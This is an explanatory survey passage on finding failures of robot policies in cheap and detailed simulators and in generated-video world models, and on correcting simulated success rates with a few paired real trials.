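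Developers can find some false alarms within a single simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) presents SimuGuard, a tool that records the physics of a robot-arm run so that developers can check a failure for faulty contacts between objects. The recording has to be complete. Replays that left out the commanded opening of the gripper reproduced the outcomes of only seven of 12 failed attempts at stacking bowls.

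### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

Detailed simulators are often too slow for a search that needs thousands of runs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first find a failure in a cheap simulator by adaptive stress testing, in which an agent learns to cause likely failures. They then adapt the failure to the detailed simulator with the backward algorithm:

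1. Replay the cheap simulator's disturbances in the detailed one. The result may not be a failure, but it provides a path to start from.
2. Start the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of this path, and train the agent to cause a failure from there.
3. When it succeeds, move the starting point four steps back and train again. If it keeps failing, move back anyway after a fixed number of attempts.
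4. After five moves in a row without a failure, reject the original failure as a false alarm of the cheap simulator.
5. Otherwise continue until the agent can cause a failure from the beginning of the run.

The agent has little to learn at each stage, because it has already learned to cause a failure from a slightly later point. The early stages are also short, so the method can reject many false alarms quickly.

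The researchers tested the method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. They made four pairs of simulators, simplifying one simulator in each pair in a different way to reduce computation, and counted the steps until a failure.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 (44.1%) | 25,600 |
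| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 (28.5%) | 57,200 |
| No smoothing of noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 (41.5%) | 112,000 |
| Much simpler sensing | 135,000 | 6,330 (4.7%) | 100,000 |

Reusing the agent trained in the less detailed simulator, where possible, further reduced the number of steps in the detailed simulator, to between 6.1% and 34% of those used by the direct search. In other trials, the reused agent found no failure where a new one did. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the old agent first and training a new one if it finds no failure.

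The percentages leave out the fast, less detailed steps. In the third row, the method needed 130,600 steps in all, compared with 44,800 for the direct search, so it saves time only if a detailed step takes at least 4.3 times as long as a fast one. A photorealistic simulator is likely to be that slow. In a trial on NVIDIA's DriveSim, the method found a failure in 4,060 detailed steps, which took ten hours, about nine seconds each. The car followed a simple hand-written rule in all these tests, so the savings for a learned controller could differ.

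The method handles the simple simulator's false alarms, but it can make missed failures more likely. Koren and colleagues warn that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the simple one, and that starting from a failure in the simple simulator steers the search away from them. If the simple simulator has no lidar, for example, it cannot produce a failure that begins with a lidar error. A developer who wants to find such failures has to reserve some of the detailed runs for a search that starts from scratch.

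## Testing robot policies in generated video

The simulators described so far store a model of the scene, with the shape and position of every object, and draw the camera images from it. To test a robot arm with a soft toy or a glass of water, a developer first has to build the object and get its physics right. A newer kind of simulator, called a world model, is a video model that has learned from recordings what a robot's cameras show after a given movement. It predicts the next images directly, without a model of the scene.

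Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team built a world simulator from Veo 2, which generates video from text, and compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports the results.

### One run inside the video model

The team first trained Veo on recordings of robots doing many different tasks, so that it could predict images from a starting image and a series of robot poses. A test run then has these steps:

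1. Take one image from each of the robot's four cameras (one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist) and join them into a single picture.
2. Give the policy these images and an instruction, such as "put the brown bar into the lunch bag's top pocket". The policy plans the next second of movement, in 50 small steps.
3. Give the video model the picture and the planned poses. It generates the frames that the four cameras would record during the movement.
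4. Show the policy the latest generated frame, from which it plans its next movements.
5. Continue until the video is eight seconds long.
6. Have a person watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.

The policy and the video model each respond to the other's output, so errors can build up. If the video model draws a cup 2 cm too far to the left, the policy reaches too far to the left, and the next frames continue from that reach. The model also doesn't store the cup's position, so a developer cannot compute an exact robustness score as in an ordinary simulator. Somebody has to judge the outcome from the images.

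### Comparing eight policies

The team tested eight versions of a policy that controls a two-armed robot. The tests covered five tasks, with different object positions, clutter, backgrounds and instructions. Some instructions contained typos or were in Spanish. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction, which the team used both in generated video and on real robots.

The video model ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but had a strong linear correlation with them.

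The team measured the ranking with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i and n is the number of policies,

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the prediction puts i and j in the wrong order]

If two policies have real success rates of 60% and 50% and the predicted ranking reverses their order, the violation is 0.10. Reversing two policies with nearly equal real success rates gives a violation close to zero.

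Neither this measure nor the correlation penalises predictions that are too low by a constant factor. If three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time and the predictions are 40%, 30% and 20%, both measures give a perfect score. A developer would pick the right policy but believe it fails on 60% of runs when it really fails on 20%.

### Editing the scene

Generated video makes it easy to change a scene. The team used an image-editing model to alter the picture from the overhead camera, and a second version of Veo filled in the other three views. They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects and tested five of the policies in them.

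For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the model predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. These predictions largely matched the real trials, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. If the correlation was computed from only four points, one for each kind of change, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

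The videos also suggested that many of the failures with unfamiliar objects happened because the policy went for a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana. RoboART, which predicts failures from edited photographs of the start of a run, could not have shown this because it never lets the policy act. But the team compared the videos with the real trials only on success rates, so it is unclear whether the real robot made this mistake as often.

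The team used the same editing to look for unsafe behaviour. A language model kept only scenes that contained a hazard, where recognising the danger required both the image and the instruction, and where something was ambiguous, such as which of two bottles to pick up. The team excluded requests that are dangerous however the robot carries them out, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without a test.

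The paper describes two failures. The robot touched a person's hand with its gripper when told to grab a red block quickly. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved unsafely in both.

This shows that the video model can predict failures that also occur in reality. The paper does not report how many scenes the team searched or whether any predicted failures did not occur in reality, so the rates of false alarms and missed failures are unknown.

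The cause of the contact with the hand is also unknown. The policy may not have distinguished the hand from the table, or it may have planned its path without accounting for the hand. Developers could move the hand a few centimetres at a time in the edited image and see whether the path changes.

### The right average from the wrong runs

An accurate average success rate is enough to choose between policies, but diagnosis requires knowing which runs fail. *PiL-World* (2026) measures agreement between real and generated runs as the difference between their average success rates. If a policy fails in 30 of 100 scenes both on the real robot and in generated video, that difference is zero whether the failures occur in the same 30 scenes or in entirely different ones.

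*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) shows how far apart the two kinds of agreement can be. The researchers took 105 real runs by seven policies and had two video models predict each run from its first images and recorded actions. One was their own model, SkeLAM, and the other was Cosmos-Predict2.5. The published percentages imply that nine of the real runs succeeded, and they give these counts:

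| Model | Real successes predicted | Real failures shown as successes | Average error in a policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 96 | 7.6 points |
| SkeLAM | 3 of 9 | 7 of 96 | 4.8 points |

One model had an average error of 7.6 points but did not predict a single success correctly. Success was so rare that always predicting failure would have given an error of only 8.6 points. SkeLAM generated ten successes against nine real ones, so its overall success rate was almost exactly right, but the real robot had failed in seven of those ten runs.

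Other models do better on individual runs. *WALL-SS* (2026) pairs 600 real runs with generated runs in which the policy reacted to the generated images. Of the 332 runs that failed in reality, 45 succeeded in the video. A developer who looked for failures only in the video would miss about one in seven of the real failures. The missed failures would matter most if they shared a cause, because the developer could then miss a whole failure mode.

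*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between average success rates in generated video and on the real robot, for six policies each tested in 90 real sessions. But the video model received the actions that the policy had already chosen in response to the real scene, so it only had to predict their consequences. This test is easier than a closed loop, and it can't be used for an edited scene, where no actions have been recorded.

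Good agreement may also not hold for the next policy. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. This is a particular problem after a repair, because the repaired policy is new.

### The right outcome for the wrong reason

Even if a run fails both in reality and in the video, the two failures may differ. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a robot has to collect a cloth. In the reference run, it grasps the cloth and drops it. In the generated run, it tries to grasp the basket. Developers who saw only the video would try to improve how the policy chooses its target, when the fault was in its grip.

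The group tested seven video models on 20 two-armed tasks with five policies. For reference, they ran each policy 50 times per task in RoboTwin, an ordinary physics simulator. Experts labelled every failure by type (a wrong plan or a badly executed one) and by the stage at which the run went wrong. They also repeated the reference runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

| Comparison with the reference runs | Repeated reference runs | Seven video models |
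|---|---|---|
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points |
| Correlation of policies' success rates | 0.94 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
| Correlation of where policies fail | 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

DW05 had the best correlation for success rates, at 0.60, but its correlation for the stage of failure was only 0.05. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the reference runs and while placing it in 16%. In video generated by another model, DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer relying on that video would collect new training data for placing blocks, although the policy's main problem was picking them up.

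Zhang and colleagues also tested how the models respond when one condition changes, which helps separate a cause from a coincidence. They chose 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate dropped sharply from one scene to the other. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

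Across all 60 pairs, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. This is partly a result of the test's design, because no model can overestimate a drop from 100% to 0%. The models also often got the direction of the change wrong. The best model for each kind of change identified the less reliable scene in 69% of pairs when an object's position changed, 59% when its orientation changed and 76% when its size changed.

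These results do not show that the Veo simulator has the same problem, because Veo was not among the seven models and most of the seven predicted success rates poorly. Each correlation also uses only five policies, three of which are the same policy trained on different amounts of data.

*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a better match. People labelled the failures of several policies in real and generated runs, and each outcome made up a similar share of both. The comparison used only 20 real runs per policy, so the true shares could differ considerably.

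### Objects that vanish and grasps that succeed too easily

Contact is hard for video models to simulate, especially with small objects. In one Veo video, a new object appeared on the table while the gripper was handling another. In other models, objects disappear. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a policy that picks up the right object but cannot place it because the object has vanished from the video. A judge who only marks success or failure would record this as a failure of the policy.

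An error of this kind looks like a failure that the policy did not cause. These false failures may look systematic, because small objects will vanish more often than large ones and the policy will seem to have trouble with small objects. To address this, RoboWorld scores progress from 0 to 5 and gives credit for what the policy achieved before the video went wrong. An automatic judge looks for errors in the wrist camera's view, where they are easiest to see, and assesses progress from the other cameras.

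The opposite error is to show a failed attempt as a success. In *DreamTrue* (2026), ordinary video models showed tasks being completed after grasps that had failed in the reference simulator. This inflated the success rates of weak policies most, because they had the most failed grasps. The researchers' own model, trained to follow the robot's actions more closely, reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

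Video models can underestimate or overestimate a robot policy's success rate, so a developer cannot assume the direction of the error. Veo's predicted success rates were too low. *Physical AI* reports that Ctrl-World's were also too low and attributes this to errors in contact and motion. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the excessive optimism to the training data. If a cup always rises when a gripper closes on it in the recordings, a model can predict the rising cup without accounting for how firmly the gripper closed. To correct this, they took successful runs and altered the actions from some point onwards, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They then carried out the altered actions and trained the models on the resulting successes and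 failures.

They tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a cup. For 27 of 30 failing runs, a model trained only on successes predicted a final image closer to a successful outcome. Two models trained with the altered runs did so for 10 and 12 of the 30.

A model can become less optimistic without predicting better. Some of the models also output a number that predicts success. On one set of simulated tasks, a retrained model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of the failing runs, but it predicted failure for 99% of the successful ones. On the tasks for which it had seen altered runs, it became much better at separating failures from successes, though its false alarms rose from 31% to 38%.

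Scoring the generated videos introduces further errors. People scored the Veo videos, which limits how many runs a team can assess, so other groups use vision-language models. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked its model judge on 48 real recordings that people had labelled. This check is sensible, but objects don't vanish in real recordings as they can in generated video, so a judge that does well on the recordings may still be misled by generated video.

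### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

If a developer knows how far a simulator is off on average, they can correct for it. Prediction-powered inference does this with a small number of paired trials, in which the real robot and the simulated one attempt the same scene. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robot arms and call their method SureSim. In its simplest form, the estimate is

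(average of N simulated scores) + (average of real score − simulated score over n pairs)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. The developer also tests it in 50 further scenes, both in simulation and on the real robot. It succeeds 40 times in simulation and 35 times on the robot, so the simulated success rate is 10 percentage points too high. The estimated real success rate is therefore 80% − 10% = 70%.

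The real robot's success rate in the 50 trials is also 70%, so the simulation doesn't change the estimate here. It helps when the 50 scenes happen to be unusually easy. If the robot succeeded in 86% of them in simulation and 76% in reality, the real trials alone would give an estimate of 76%. The corrected estimate would still be 70%, because the 1,000 simulated runs show that scenes are normally harder.

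How much this helps depends on whether the simulator and the robot fail in the same scenes. The variance of the estimate is

Var(real − simulated) / n + Var(simulated) / N

In the example, the second term contributes a standard error of only 1.3 points. The first term's contribution depends on how many pairs have mismatched outcomes. In each row below, the policy succeeds in 40 of the 50 paired scenes in the simulator and in 35 on the real robot.

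| Only the simulator succeeds | Only the robot succeeds | Standard error of the estimate | Real trials alone that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs | 0 pairs | 4.4 points | 107 |
| 7 pairs | 2 pairs | 6.0 points | 59 |
| 10 pairs | 5 pairs | 7.7 points | 35 |

In the first row, 50 real trials combined with simulation give an estimate as precise as 107 real trials alone. In the last row, the developer would have gotten a better estimate by ignoring the simulator. The average success rates are the same in all three rows, so comparing them would not reveal this difference. More simulation would not help much. In the second row, even an unlimited number of simulated runs would reduce the standard error only from 6.0 to 5.8 points.

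Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a physics simulator and about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They averaged each simulated result over several slightly different starting positions so that it would agree more often with its paired real trial. They measured how well a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate handled the other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated runs, the 90% confidence interval was 16 points wide, compared with 18.7 points for the real trials alone. SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by more than a quarter for this policy and by more than a fifth for a second one.

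The saving for the second policy depended on the choice of starting positions. With four positions, the correlation was 0.59. When the researchers left out the most difficult position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim no longer helped. The simulator apparently distinguished easy positions from difficult ones, but it could not predict which objects the robot would drop from the easy ones.

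Badithela and colleagues suggest video models as a next step, because new scenes are much easier to set up in them. The correction would work the same way and would handle a constant bias like Veo's. But a developer has to choose the paired scenes at random. The two unsafe scenes that the Gemini team recreated would not qualify, because the team chose them after the video showed a failure.

The correction also applies only to the average over all the scenes. It cannot identify which of the 200 failures among the 1,000 simulated runs would happen on the real robot. A developer who suspects that red tables cause failures can correct the success rate for red tables separately, but needs paired scenes with red tables. If only five of the 50 paired scenes have a red table, that correction is based on five real trials.
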